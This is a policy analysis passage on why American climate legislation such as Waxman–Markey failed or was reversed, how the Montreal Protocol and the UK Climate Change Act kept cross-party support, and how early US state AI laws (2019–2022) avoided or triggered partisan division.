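The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 was the closest Congress has come to a national limit on greenhouse gases. The bill is usually called Waxman–Markey, after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Its main tool was cap-and-trade. George H. W. Bush's Republican administration had backed a similar system in 1990 to reduce acid rain, and it cut emissions more than forecast, at a lower cost than expected.

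*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) traces the bill to the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, launched in 2007 by the heads of more than two dozen large companies and the leaders of several big environmental organisations. Its members assumed that business support would bring Republican votes. They negotiated a detailed blueprint and published it in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office.

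The bill aimed to cut American emissions to 20% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It covered the sources of about 85% of emissions. Companies would need one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent that they emitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* compares the bill with its Senate counterpart and shows roughly how much the sponsors conceded to win support.

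| Group | What the bill offered |
|---|---|
| Electricity and gas distributors, refiners, some coal generators and energy-intensive manufacturers | Free allowances. The government would have auctioned only about 16% of allowances in 2016 and about 65% by 2030 |
| Companies under the cap | Permission to meet part of their obligation (27% in 2016) with offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions somewhere the cap does not reach |
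| Farmers and foresters | An offset programme under the Department of Agriculture, not the EPA |
| Manufacturers with foreign competitors | A rule that importers must buy special allowances for some goods from countries with weak climate policies |
| Low-income households | Most of the money from the early auctions |
| Opponents of EPA regulation | Limits on the EPA's existing power over greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act |

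The last concession was large because the Supreme Court had confirmed in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Environmental groups were offering to give up part of that power in return for a cap that did not yet exist.

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records 211 Democrats and eight Republicans in favour, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. Without the eight Republican votes, the bill would have failed. According to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House*, the Democratic opponents mostly reflected the worries of farming areas and of southern and midwestern states that rely on coal power. The Republican supporters came mainly from coastal states.

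### Why it died in the Senate

Opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Earlier cap-and-trade bills had fallen well short, with 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. Six Republicans voted for the 2003 bill and ten Democrats voted against it. By late 2009 Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 seats, so they needed a Republican vote for every coal-state Democrat who defected. If ten Democrats had defected again and six Republicans had crossed over, a cap-and-trade bill would have had 56 votes.

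No Republican senator crossed over to support the climate bill. In August 2009 Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats at local meetings, and advertising campaigns targeted senators who would have to vote on the bill. A Senate committee approved its own version in November, but repeated attempts at compromise failed. John McCain, who had sponsored the 2003 and 2005 bills, gradually withdrew from the effort. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one participant told Skocpol. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on passing the bill.

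The bill's concessions to industry did not stop opponents from calling it extreme. In a post-mortem in Grist (2010), a campaigner recalled that the Tea Party had called a very moderate bill a radical takeover of the energy industry before the bill's supporters could organise a reply. A later Grist article, *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, concluded that a small group with intense feelings influences politicians more than broad but shallow public support does.

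Skocpol compares the bill with Obama's health insurance law, which passed in the same Congress without a Republican vote in the Senate. Health reformers had expected a party fight, so they built a network of unions and community groups in dozens of states to put pressure on Democrats. Climate campaigners expected a bipartisan deal that the Republican Party no longer wanted, and they put more money into negotiation among insiders and into advertising. The gap between the parties' average environmental voting scores in Congress had grown from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, on a scale of 100.

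There are other explanations for the failure. Skocpol doubts that the recession was decisive, because the House passed the climate bill and Congress passed the health law during it. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), by an economist, gives the recession more weight, citing research that found online searches for global warming fell in states where unemployment rose. In These Times' *Giant Green Steps* doubts that a more energetic movement would have helped, given the Senate's 60-vote rule.

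Industry lobbying also played a part. The University of Chicago's *Lessons learned from the last major U.S. climate bill* reports an estimate that lobbying by companies with a stake in the bill cut its chance of passing by 13 percent, a loss the researchers valued at $60 billion in expected climate damage. *Learning from past climate policy failures*, a post by one of the researchers, shows that the odds of a climate law in a prediction market were falling after the summer of 2009. This was before the Republican Scott Brown won a Massachusetts Senate seat in January 2010 and deprived the Democrats of their sixtieth vote.

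The party split explains why no Republican senator would vote for the bill, but the Democrats needed Republican votes despite holding 60 seats because of coal and the Senate's rules. Republican support at the 2003 level would probably not have been enough. The failure of Waxman–Markey is therefore good evidence that the split made a climate law harder to pass, but weaker evidence that the law would have passed without it.

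### Treaties and rules that did not last

American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed each time the presidency has changed party since the country joined in 2016 under Obama. The United States left under Donald Trump. It rejoined on 19 February 2021 under Joe Biden and left again on 27 January 2026, in Trump's second term, according to a tracker kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

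Trump is also taking the country out of the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). The American government sent no official delegation to the convention's annual summit in Turkey in November 2026. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that Democratic politicians, whose party had just won the congressional elections, went anyway and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris agreement.

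Cross-party agreement helped the American commitment to the convention last more than 30 years, through several changes of party in the White House, but did not protect it from withdrawal. A Republican president supported the treaty and the Senate approved it, yet a later president could begin the withdrawal by sending a letter.

The EPA has also reversed domestic climate rules. In 2009 it issued its endangerment finding, a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which became the legal basis for federal limits on them. On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and the vehicle emission standards that depended on it, and on 17 September it repealed most of the carbon standards it had set for power plants in 2024 (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). Environmental and health groups challenged both decisions in the federal appeals court in Washington,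 D.C., which had not issued a final ruling on either by early December.

Waxman–Markey would have replaced part of the EPA's regulatory power with a cap written into law. After the bill failed, federal limits on greenhouse gases depended largely on what each president's EPA chose to do. A cap could have been repealed too, but Congress would have had to vote to do it.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

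Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without a single Republican vote, using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The law offered tax credits for clean energy and hundreds of billions of dollars in grants and loans.

In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It cancelled most of the grant and loan programmes, phased out the credits for wind and solar power, and restricted other credits. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026) gives 4 July 2026 as the end date for credits for wind and solar projects not yet under construction. Incentives for geothermal energy, advanced nuclear power and large-scale storage remain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Year Later, Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill Act* argues that these incentives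 may do more to cut global emissions than the credits Congress ended.

*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026), a commentary published by an energy research centre at MIT, comes closest to estimating the effect of the reversal. It uses a computer model to compare two versions of the American power sector between 2025 and 2035. One keeps the Inflation Reduction Act and Biden's environmental rules for power plants, while the other has the 2025 law and no such rules. The second version achieves 74% of the first's growth in clean generating capacity and 67% of its emissions cuts, both measured from 2021.

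Onshore wind makes up most of the shortfall in clean energy and is the only technology or measure to lose more than half of its expected gain. DiGangi (2026), in *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study*, reports that 82% of the expected generation from large solar plants remains. In the model, existing fossil-fuel plants fill most of the gap, producing 19% more electricity than under the original policies.

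These figures could be wrong in either direction. The model does not fully reflect the Trump administration's permit freezes, stop-work orders and tariffs, which have slowed construction further. But Bermel thinks the original law would probably have fallen short of its projections too, because developers were already struggling to get permits and connect to the grid.

The estimate also covers only the change of policy. Uncertainty has a separate cost if companies hold back because they expect the next government to rewrite the rules, but there is little evidence of this. A court threw out official guidance on the credits weeks before the July deadline, with little likely effect on projects (Acharya 2026, *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*). Many large solar developers had planned ahead for the deadline (Marshall 2026, *5 questions answered as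 solar tax credits phase out*). Companies seem to cope fairly well with a change when they know its date in advance. Sudden changes, such as an order to stop building, are probably more expensive, but Bermel's figures do not show their cost separately.

### Cheap technology and other obstacles

American climate policy may, however, have mattered less than either party believed. Emissions have fallen well below their 2005 level without a national cap, mainly because natural gas, and later wind and solar power, replaced coal in power stations. Canary Media's *Trump's ‘big, beautiful’ law was supposed to kill clean energy* reports that renewable energy has withstood the loss of its tax credits. Bermel argues that technology costs and growing electricity demand set the direction of the transition, while policy sets its pace and scale.

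Delay matters because much of the carbon dioxide a country emits in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries. Public subsidies in several countries also helped make solar panels and batteries cheap. But the reply is right that the split did not stop the transition, which exposes a weakness in the comparison with AI. Americans could disagree about climate policy and the country could still cut emissions because a cheap alternative to coal arrived. If making advanced AI safe turns out to be cheap, companies may do it without much legislation, and a party split would do limited harm. If it is expensive, the split would do more harm than the one over climate did.

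A related reply is that other obstacles matter more than party. Bermel argues that slow permits and a shortage of transmission lines limit how fast anyone can build clean energy, and that these limits apply under both sets of policies. Restoring the wind and solar credits would help developers reach the limit but would not raise it. On this account, some of the delay people blame on partisanship would have happened anyway. But removing the obstacles takes legislation, so a divided Congress may be part of why they persist.

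### Whether a party-line law is worth more

The Inflation Reduction Act is the best argument for passing climate policy without the other party. Democrats passed it alone, and it has kept about two thirds of its expected emissions cuts in the power sector even after Republicans took power and rewrote it. Waxman–Markey, which its backers designed to attract Republicans, never became law. The Affordable Care Act, another large reform, also passed on party lines while the search for a bipartisan climate deal failed.

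Passing climate law through the budget procedure has drawbacks. The procedure allows only measures on taxes and spending, so Democrats could subsidise clean energy but could not cap emissions. They also needed to control the House, the Senate and the presidency at once and keep the support of their coal-state members, and they did not pass a major climate law until 2022, 13 years after the House vote on Waxman–Markey. Their opponents then needed only the same narrow majority to undo much of it. A law with wide support would probably have been safer, but only a party-line law could have passed in 2022.

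### False balance

Another objection is that looking for a middle ground itself caused delay. False balance means presenting a question as evenly disputed when the evidence strongly favours one side. If 95 of 100 climate scientists accept a finding and a reporter quotes one scientist from each side, readers will reasonably guess that the field is evenly split. American newspapers and congressional committees gave that impression in the 1990s.

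Opponents of emissions limits worked to produce the split. Skocpol draws on a study by the social scientists Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, who found 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had published 130 of them or had ties to their authors. Skocpol also cites the sociologist Robert Brulle, who estimates that opponents of climate policy spent much less than the environmental movement but put nearly all of it into politics and culture. Anyone who looks for the truth halfway between two camps gives both a reason to take a more extreme position, and a camp with money for books and experts can do so easily.

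The objection is a sound warning about beliefs, but the evidence that false balance delayed legislation is indirect. Skocpol accepts that the books do not prove why Republicans in Congress moved to the right. The mainstream press had largely abandoned equal treatment by 2006, yet cap-and-trade bills still failed in 2008 and 2010. Doubt about the science persisted after coverage changed. The campaigner who wrote in Grist had assumed that the IPCC's 2007 report ended the argument about the science, but opponents revived it in November 2009 with emails stolen from climate researchers at a British university. Reporters who described disagreement among scientists when James Hansen testified in 1988 were accurate, because the science was not yet settled.

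False balance is a problem with beliefs halfway between two sides, but people can support a compromise policy without holding such a belief. The Republicans who wrote the 2025 law kept support for geothermal energy, nuclear power and storage while their party's president was withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement. They could do this without accepting any particular view of the climate, because those technologies also supply electricity when the grid needs it.

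## Where agreement lasted longer: the ozone treaty and the UK Climate Change Act

Americans disagree about climate change more than people in other rich countries do, and in some of those countries left and right long held similar views. Two cases help explain what can hold the sides together. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that is still in force. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 kept the support of the main parties for 17 years, until the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

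### How unusual the American gap is

In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries and territories whether they would change how they live and work to help reduce the effects of climate change. Courthouse News reported that 94% of Americans on the political left were willing, compared with 45% on the right. That gap was almost twice as large as in any other place surveyed, according to AI Impacts. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven places: Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

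Bitter party politics does not seem to explain why some countries are more divided over the environment than others. France and South Korea have about as much party conflict as the United States but almost none over the environment. Across the 14 countries covered by both this survey and another on party conflict, AI Impacts found no correlation between party conflict in general and division over the environment.

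Pew's question is a limited guide to support for policy, because a person may be willing to drive less and still oppose a carbon tax. Opinion has also changed since 2021. *Global climate change as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. In 15 of them, people on the left were much more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat. The United States still had the widest gap, with 84% of liberals and 20% of conservatives holding that view. In Poland the share on the right had dropped from 63% to 40% in three years. Among Germans, 25% of those who liked the hard-right party Alternative for Germany saw a major threat, compared with 78% of those who disliked it. Concern also fell among the general public in many rich countries, so some of the decline on the right is part of a wider trend.

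Politicians are further apart on climate change than the people they represent. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, surveyed 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, not including Britain or the United States. Participants rated their belief in human-caused climate change from 1 to 7. Fairly left-leaning and fairly right-leaning citizens differed by 0.56 points on average, while politicians with the same leanings differed by 1.32. Right-leaning politicians averaged 4.53 and right-leaning citizens 4.89. In some countries, only about a fifth of members of parliament replied, and a single survey can't show whether politicians lead their voters or follow them. But the results suggest that a party's leaders can turn against climate policy while many of their voters still accept the science.

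### How the ozone treaty won support

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

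When countries signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, the theory behind it was well supported, but scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The aircraft measurements that convinced most of them came out shortly afterwards. Governments therefore acted on strong but incomplete evidence of a serious risk, much as they did when they signed the climate convention in 1992, so the state of the science can't fully explain why one agreement held better than the other.

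Reagan's administration was divided over the treaty. Newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, thought people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts, and the president's economic advisers found that the benefits would far exceed the costs. Reagan sided with the treaty's supporters. The EPA later estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancer deaths, were more than 100 times the cost. By its figures, the United States would have gained even if no other country had cut CFCs. Cutting greenhouse gases was less attractive, because it cost far more and much of the benefit would go to other countries and later generations.

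The industry was also small. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply but earned only a few per cent of its revenue from them. DuPont researched substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work because customers had no reason to pay more for them. In 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market, but their European competitors had not. A worldwide limit would restrict them all and create demand for substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the hope of selling substitutes influenced DuPont, since it had none ready for sale.

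The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to sign would lose those export markets. Developing countries accepted limits too, but had ten more years to meet them. This avoided the objection American senators raised before Kyoto, that developing countries would face no limits.

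The first targets were modest, with industrial countries promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But the treaty required expert reviews at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority of members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, as long as those members accounted for at least half of consumption. The change then bound every member without another round of ratification. In 1990 members used this power to set an end date of 2000 for CFCs in industrial countries, and in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996. A government could accept the original treaty without believing the worst forecasts, because members could change the schedule as the evidence changed.

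Britain, home to the major CFC producer ICI, resisted strong controls during the negotiations and came to support them later than the United States did. Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, called for much deeper cuts in 1988, when the evidence had become stronger and ICI was moving towards a phase-out. Her government then hosted the 1990 meeting that set the end date for CFCs and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

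The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988. Ten days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

A better test of the agreement came after the Republicans won the House in 1994. Tom DeLay, one of the party's leaders there, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out, and a House subcommittee held a hearing at which sceptics of the science spoke. But companies that made and used CFCs had by then invested in substitutes, and their trade association opposed any delay. The ban took effect on schedule in 1996. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty that limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Manufacturers strongly supported the amendment, and it passed by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, only a month after the party-line vote on the Inflation Reduction Act.

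### How both British parties came to want a climate law

Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) traces the Climate Change Act to a bill that Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams of the environmental group Friends of the Earth wrote in early 2005 because they thought the Labour government's climate plan was inadequate. One backbench MP from each of the three main parties introduced the bill in Parliament that July, and 412 MPs eventually backed the campaign.

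David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and took up climate change to improve his party's image. In September 2006 he published his own bill, and in October he pressed the Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, to say whether there would be a law. Labour had been resisting, but a former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, recalled him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The government announced its own bill in November. According to Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, Cameron's enthusiasm also helped Miliband persuade a sceptical Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, to accept legally binding targets.

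Party competition helped to produce the consensus. Cameron gained by attacking Labour for doing too little, and Labour could answer only by doing more. In the final Commons vote, on 28 October 2008, MPs passed the Climate Change Bill by 463 to 3 (AEF, *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’*, 2008).

Conservative support was shallower than that result suggests. The bill had passed an earlier vote in June by 344 to 3, but the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in a motion, *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill* (2008), that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it. He asked Cameron to keep the party from backsliding.

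### How the Act works

The Act's designers wanted a commitment that would last longer than any one government. It has four main parts.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | What it leaves to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal target for 2050 | An 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels, raised in 2019 to net zero | How to reach it |
| Carbon budgets | A legal limit on total emissions over each five-year period, set 12 years ahead | The level of each budget, if Parliament approves |
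| Climate Change Committee | Independent advice on each budget and a yearly report on progress | Whether to accept the advice |
| Duties on ministers | Policies capable of meeting the budgets, and replies to the committee's reports | The choice of policies |

A five-year budget allows for a cold winter or a weak economy, which can distort a single year's emissions, and it limits cumulative emissions, which determine how much the planet warms. The seventh budget allows 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million tonnes a year. Budgets are set 12 years ahead, so ministers usually decide on limits that their successors will have to meet. This gives investors notice, but it also makes it easy to promise more than a later government wants to deliver.

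Cameron had wanted a stronger committee with the power to adjust the targets, but Labour refused and ministers kept control of them. The courts still enforced the government's duty to have a workable plan. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the Conservative government's plan for meeting the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in 2024 it also ruled against the revised plan.

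### Emissions since 2008

British emissions were about a fifth below their 1990 level in 2008 and about 54% below it in 2024. The country met each of the first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. Coal supplied about a third of its electricity when the Act passed, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024.

The Act deserves only part of the credit for the fall in emissions. Emissions were already falling in 2008, and the financial crisis and the pandemic each pushed them down further. Much of the fall in power-station emissions came from subsidies for wind power and a tax on carbon, which Parliament introduced through other laws. The figures also leave out emissions from making the goods that Britain imports. But the Act gave governments of different parties the same goal for long enough to close the coal plants. Five Conservative prime ministers governed under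 it, and one, Theresa May, strengthened the target to net zero in 2019.

### How the consensus broke

Rishi Sunak, the last of those five, weakened some net-zero policies in 2023 and argued that MPs should see the plans for a carbon budget before voting on it. Under his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, the party promised on 2 October 2025 to repeal the Act if it won the next election.

Badenoch accepted that climate change is real but argued that the Act had raised costs. The BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation* quotes her as saying that it "did nothing to cut global emissions". The party's main example was a scheme, announced by a Conservative government, that fines boiler manufacturers for selling too few heat pumps. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) promises to replace the law with an energy strategy that puts low prices first.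 Such a strategy would not bind later governments to any level of emissions.

Reform UK, which was then leading the polls, already wanted to abandon net zero. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) lists 45 false or misleading claims by its leaders. Its deputy leader, Richard Tice, has denied that there is evidence that humans influence the climate, and says a Reform government would cancel existing contracts for renewable energy. Both parties oppose the net-zero target, but only Reform's leaders attack the science behind it.

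Some of the strongest replies to Badenoch came from Conservatives. May called repeal a "retrograde step", and Alok Sharma, who had presided over the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, accused the party of putting short-term politics first. Business groups warned that repeal would undermine investment and lead to job losses (Murray, *'A terrible decision for business'*). Badenoch answered that keeping the law was "nonsensical" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

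Carbon Brief's 2025 article objects that the Act doesn't require ministers to adopt any particular policy, which is correct but understates how much the law constrains them. A government that rejected heat pumps would have to find the same emissions cuts elsewhere, and one that did much less overall would be breaking the law, as the two court rulings showed.

The cost estimates favour the defenders. The Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or about 0.2% of national income. The government's independent budget forecaster estimates that warming of 3°C could shrink the British economy by 8% by the early 2070s. But Britain can't prevent that damage alone, since it produces about 1% of the world's emissions. Defenders reply that countries producing 1% or less each together account for a third of the total, and that 69 countries now have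 framework climate laws, compared with four in 2008. Several of those countries copied the British law.

Electricity prices are harder for the Act's defenders to justify. British industry pays more for electricity than industry in any European Union country. Jim Watson, an energy researcher at University College London, argues that gas prices were the main cause of high bills but accepts that climate policies also contribute.

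### Where things stood in late 2026

Parliament had to approve the seventh carbon budget by the end of June 2026. On 23 June the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 for a Conservative motion regretting the budget (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The motion had no legal effect. The only Conservative to vote against it was Lord Deben, formerly John Gummer, who had helped introduce the original climate change bill in 2005.

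The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93. The table compares that vote, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), with Carbon Brief's breakdown of the 2008 vote. Carbon Brief's figures appear to include the MPs who counted the votes.

| Party | Climate Change Bill, October 2008 | Seventh carbon budget, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 263 for | 264 for, none against |
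| Conservative | 131 for, 5 against | None for, 85 against |
| Liberal Democrat | 52 for | 50 for, none against |
| Reform UK | Did not exist | None for, 6 against |

Claire Coutinho voted against the budget. As energy secretary in the last Conservative government, she had written of its "unwavering commitment" to the emissions targets.

The two sides now argue mostly about energy bills. The UK government defended the new budget as protection against fossil fuel shocks like those that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war. In a Lords motion, the Conservatives predicted that the budget would raise prices and speed up industrial decline.

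The Act is safe for now because Labour has 403 of the 650 seats in the Commons, and both Houses would have to pass a new law to repeal it. A backbench *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) was before the Commons in September, but such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The barrister Estelle Dehon argues that repealing the Act without a similar replacement would breach several of Britain's international obligations, so a future government that did this might face legal challenges.

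Labour's position has become less certain. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham affirms climate commitments*, reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said his commitment to tackling climate change "completely stands". But he was under pressure over two North Sea oil and gas fields that ministers had yet to decide on. Davis (2026), in *Pragmatic or performative?*, warns that Burnham could lose would-be Labour voters if his decisions don't match his words. Paul (2026), in *Cop out?*, reports that the cost of living has displaced the environment among the concerns of voters and many politicians. Labour also faces competition from the Greens, and the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, has presented a "common sense" approach as the way to hold them off, according to PoliticsHome's *Energy Secretary Says 'Common Sense' Approach To Climate Change Can Beat The Greens* (2026).

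### Why one agreement held and the other broke

The ozone treaty turned its most powerful opponents into supporters. Once companies had built factories for the substitutes, a return to CFCs would have cost them money, so DeLay's bill found little support in the industry it was meant to help. The Climate Change Act also gave some industries, such as wind power, a reason to support it, and business groups defended it. But it could not give households a similar reason. The early emissions cuts came largely from power stations, where few people noticed the change. Later cuts depend on the boilers and cars that people buy, and the Conservatives used boilers as their example when they turned against the law.

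Competition for votes is a rival explanation. Cameron took up climate change when his party needed to win over moderate voters, while Badenoch rejected the Act when Reform was ahead in the polls and competing for voters on the right. The incentive that built the consensus could therefore have helped to end it. The evidence isn't enough to separate the two explanations, because high energy prices and Reform's rise came at about the same time. There is little sign, though, of a large split among voters before the parties divided. Pew found no significant difference between left and right in Britain in 2021, and *Attitudes to climate change risk* cites earlier research that found only slightly more support for climate policy among Labour voters than among Conservative ones.

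The Act's legal design delayed the break between the parties more than it prevented it. A British government would have to win votes in both Houses to drop the 2050 target, whereas an American president can leave a climate treaty without a vote. That helped the target survive changes of prime minister. But the Act could not stop a party from campaigning for repeal. The Conservatives had helped shape it under Cameron, but this did not restrain his successors, and Badenoch called it Labour's law. The committee gave the parties a common set of figures as long as they shared the goal. When the Conservatives abandoned the goal, they attacked the committee too, and Badenoch falsely told an interviewer that it wanted people to eat insects.

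The consensus also spared the Act much scrutiny. The Commons approved the net-zero target in 2019 without a recorded vote. Two years later a committee dealt with the sixth carbon budget, which never had a full Commons debate, according to *Analysis* by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British non-profit. This made the targets easy to tighten, but Sunak could fairly complain that MPs had voted for them without examining what they would involve. Members of the ozone treaty also tightened its schedule with little public argument, but by then manufacturers had found replacements for CFCs, and most people hardly noticed when their next refrigerator used a different gas.

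## Early AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, 2019–2022

American states began to regulate AI before ChatGPT existed, and several of their first laws passed with votes from both parties. Party leaders had given legislators few cues on AI, much as they had given Congress few on global warming in the 1980s. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examine why these legislators agreed so often and what divided them when they did not. They conclude that the agreement owed more to the choices of sponsors and lobbyists than to the nature of the technology, and they suspect that some of it was shallow.

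### A survey and four case studies

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. The offices of 129 legislators in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, length of service and chamber, but 65% were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in AI than those who don't.

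The sample had only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it is easy to overstate how much the two groups agreed. With groups of that size, the gap between them must reach about 18 points before a researcher can confidently rule out chance. A moderate difference could therefore exist even if the finding is "no significant difference."

The researchers chose their case studies from 19 state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022. Most only promoted AI or set up a body to study it, so they kept the few that regulated it, reasoning that the parties usually divide over regulation. They read the bills, votes and testimony for five laws, which they grouped into four cases, and left out an Alabama law on facial recognition because too few records were available.

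They looked only at bills that became law, so they could not observe any that failed because the parties disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a statistical analysis of state AI bills, found that a bill was significantly more likely to pass when its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. This suggests that a sample of enacted laws will contain too few bills from the weaker party.

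### Four partisan triggers

A partisan trigger is a feature of a proposal that sets off existing party loyalties. Jacobson and colleagues look for triggers in four places.

One factor is how legislators define the problem. A legislator can object to hiring software because nobody knows how it works or because it may reject black applicants. The second objection brings in an argument about race that the parties were having long before the software existed.

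People who agree about a problem can also divide over the policy tool used to address it. A duty to notify job applicants places little burden on an employer, but a duty to report data to the state raises the old dispute about the size of government. This resembles solution aversion, although the researchers studied votes on bills, not belief in the problem.

Legislators also take cues from stakeholders, the people and organisations who take part in the debate. When a civil rights group or an insurance company testifies, legislators can tell which side their party usually takes, but testimony from a computer science professor is a less clear cue.

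The last trigger is the policy area to which an issue is attached. Political scientists call such an area a policy subsystem, meaning the committees, agencies, lobbyists and familiar arguments that have grown up around a subject such as criminal justice or education. AI had no subsystem of its own in 2019 but touched many others, so a bill's sponsor could choose among them. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A limit on facial recognition, for example, can be proposed as a policing, privacy or schools bill, and each version will attract different supporters and opponents. Subsystem shopping differs from the better-known "venue shopping", in which campaigners take an issue to a friendlier institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

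"Shopping" implies that sponsors chose deliberately, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the policy area mattered. The case studies draw on hearings, votes and background research about the participants, which are better evidence of what sponsors did than of why they did it.

### Agreement on urgency, disagreement on tools

The survey found that 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) agreed that AI needs careful management, but that is an easy statement to accept. The parties also had similar views on privacy and on whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but they were much further apart on formal regulation and on particular uses of AI.

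| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: recommendations of products, news and posts | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
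| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Just over half of the Republicans preferred softer oversight, such as monitoring and incentives, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support a law that would increase the government's own expertise in AI. After privacy laws, the most popular kind of law would require companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and only 45% of legislators supported it. Many legislators who wanted to act quickly had not decided what to do.

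Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to. But on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined which answers tended to go together among the 91 legislators who answered all the relevant questions in early 2022. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and had little to do with party. A weaker pattern, which accounted for 21%, was related to party.

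### Idaho: from bias to transparency

Courts in much of Idaho use risk-assessment tools to help decide whether a person under arrest should wait for trial in jail or at home. The tool in Ada County, which includes Boise, uses the answers to eight questions, such as whether the person has failed to appear in court before, to calculate a score from 0 to 14. A judge sees the score but does not have to follow it.

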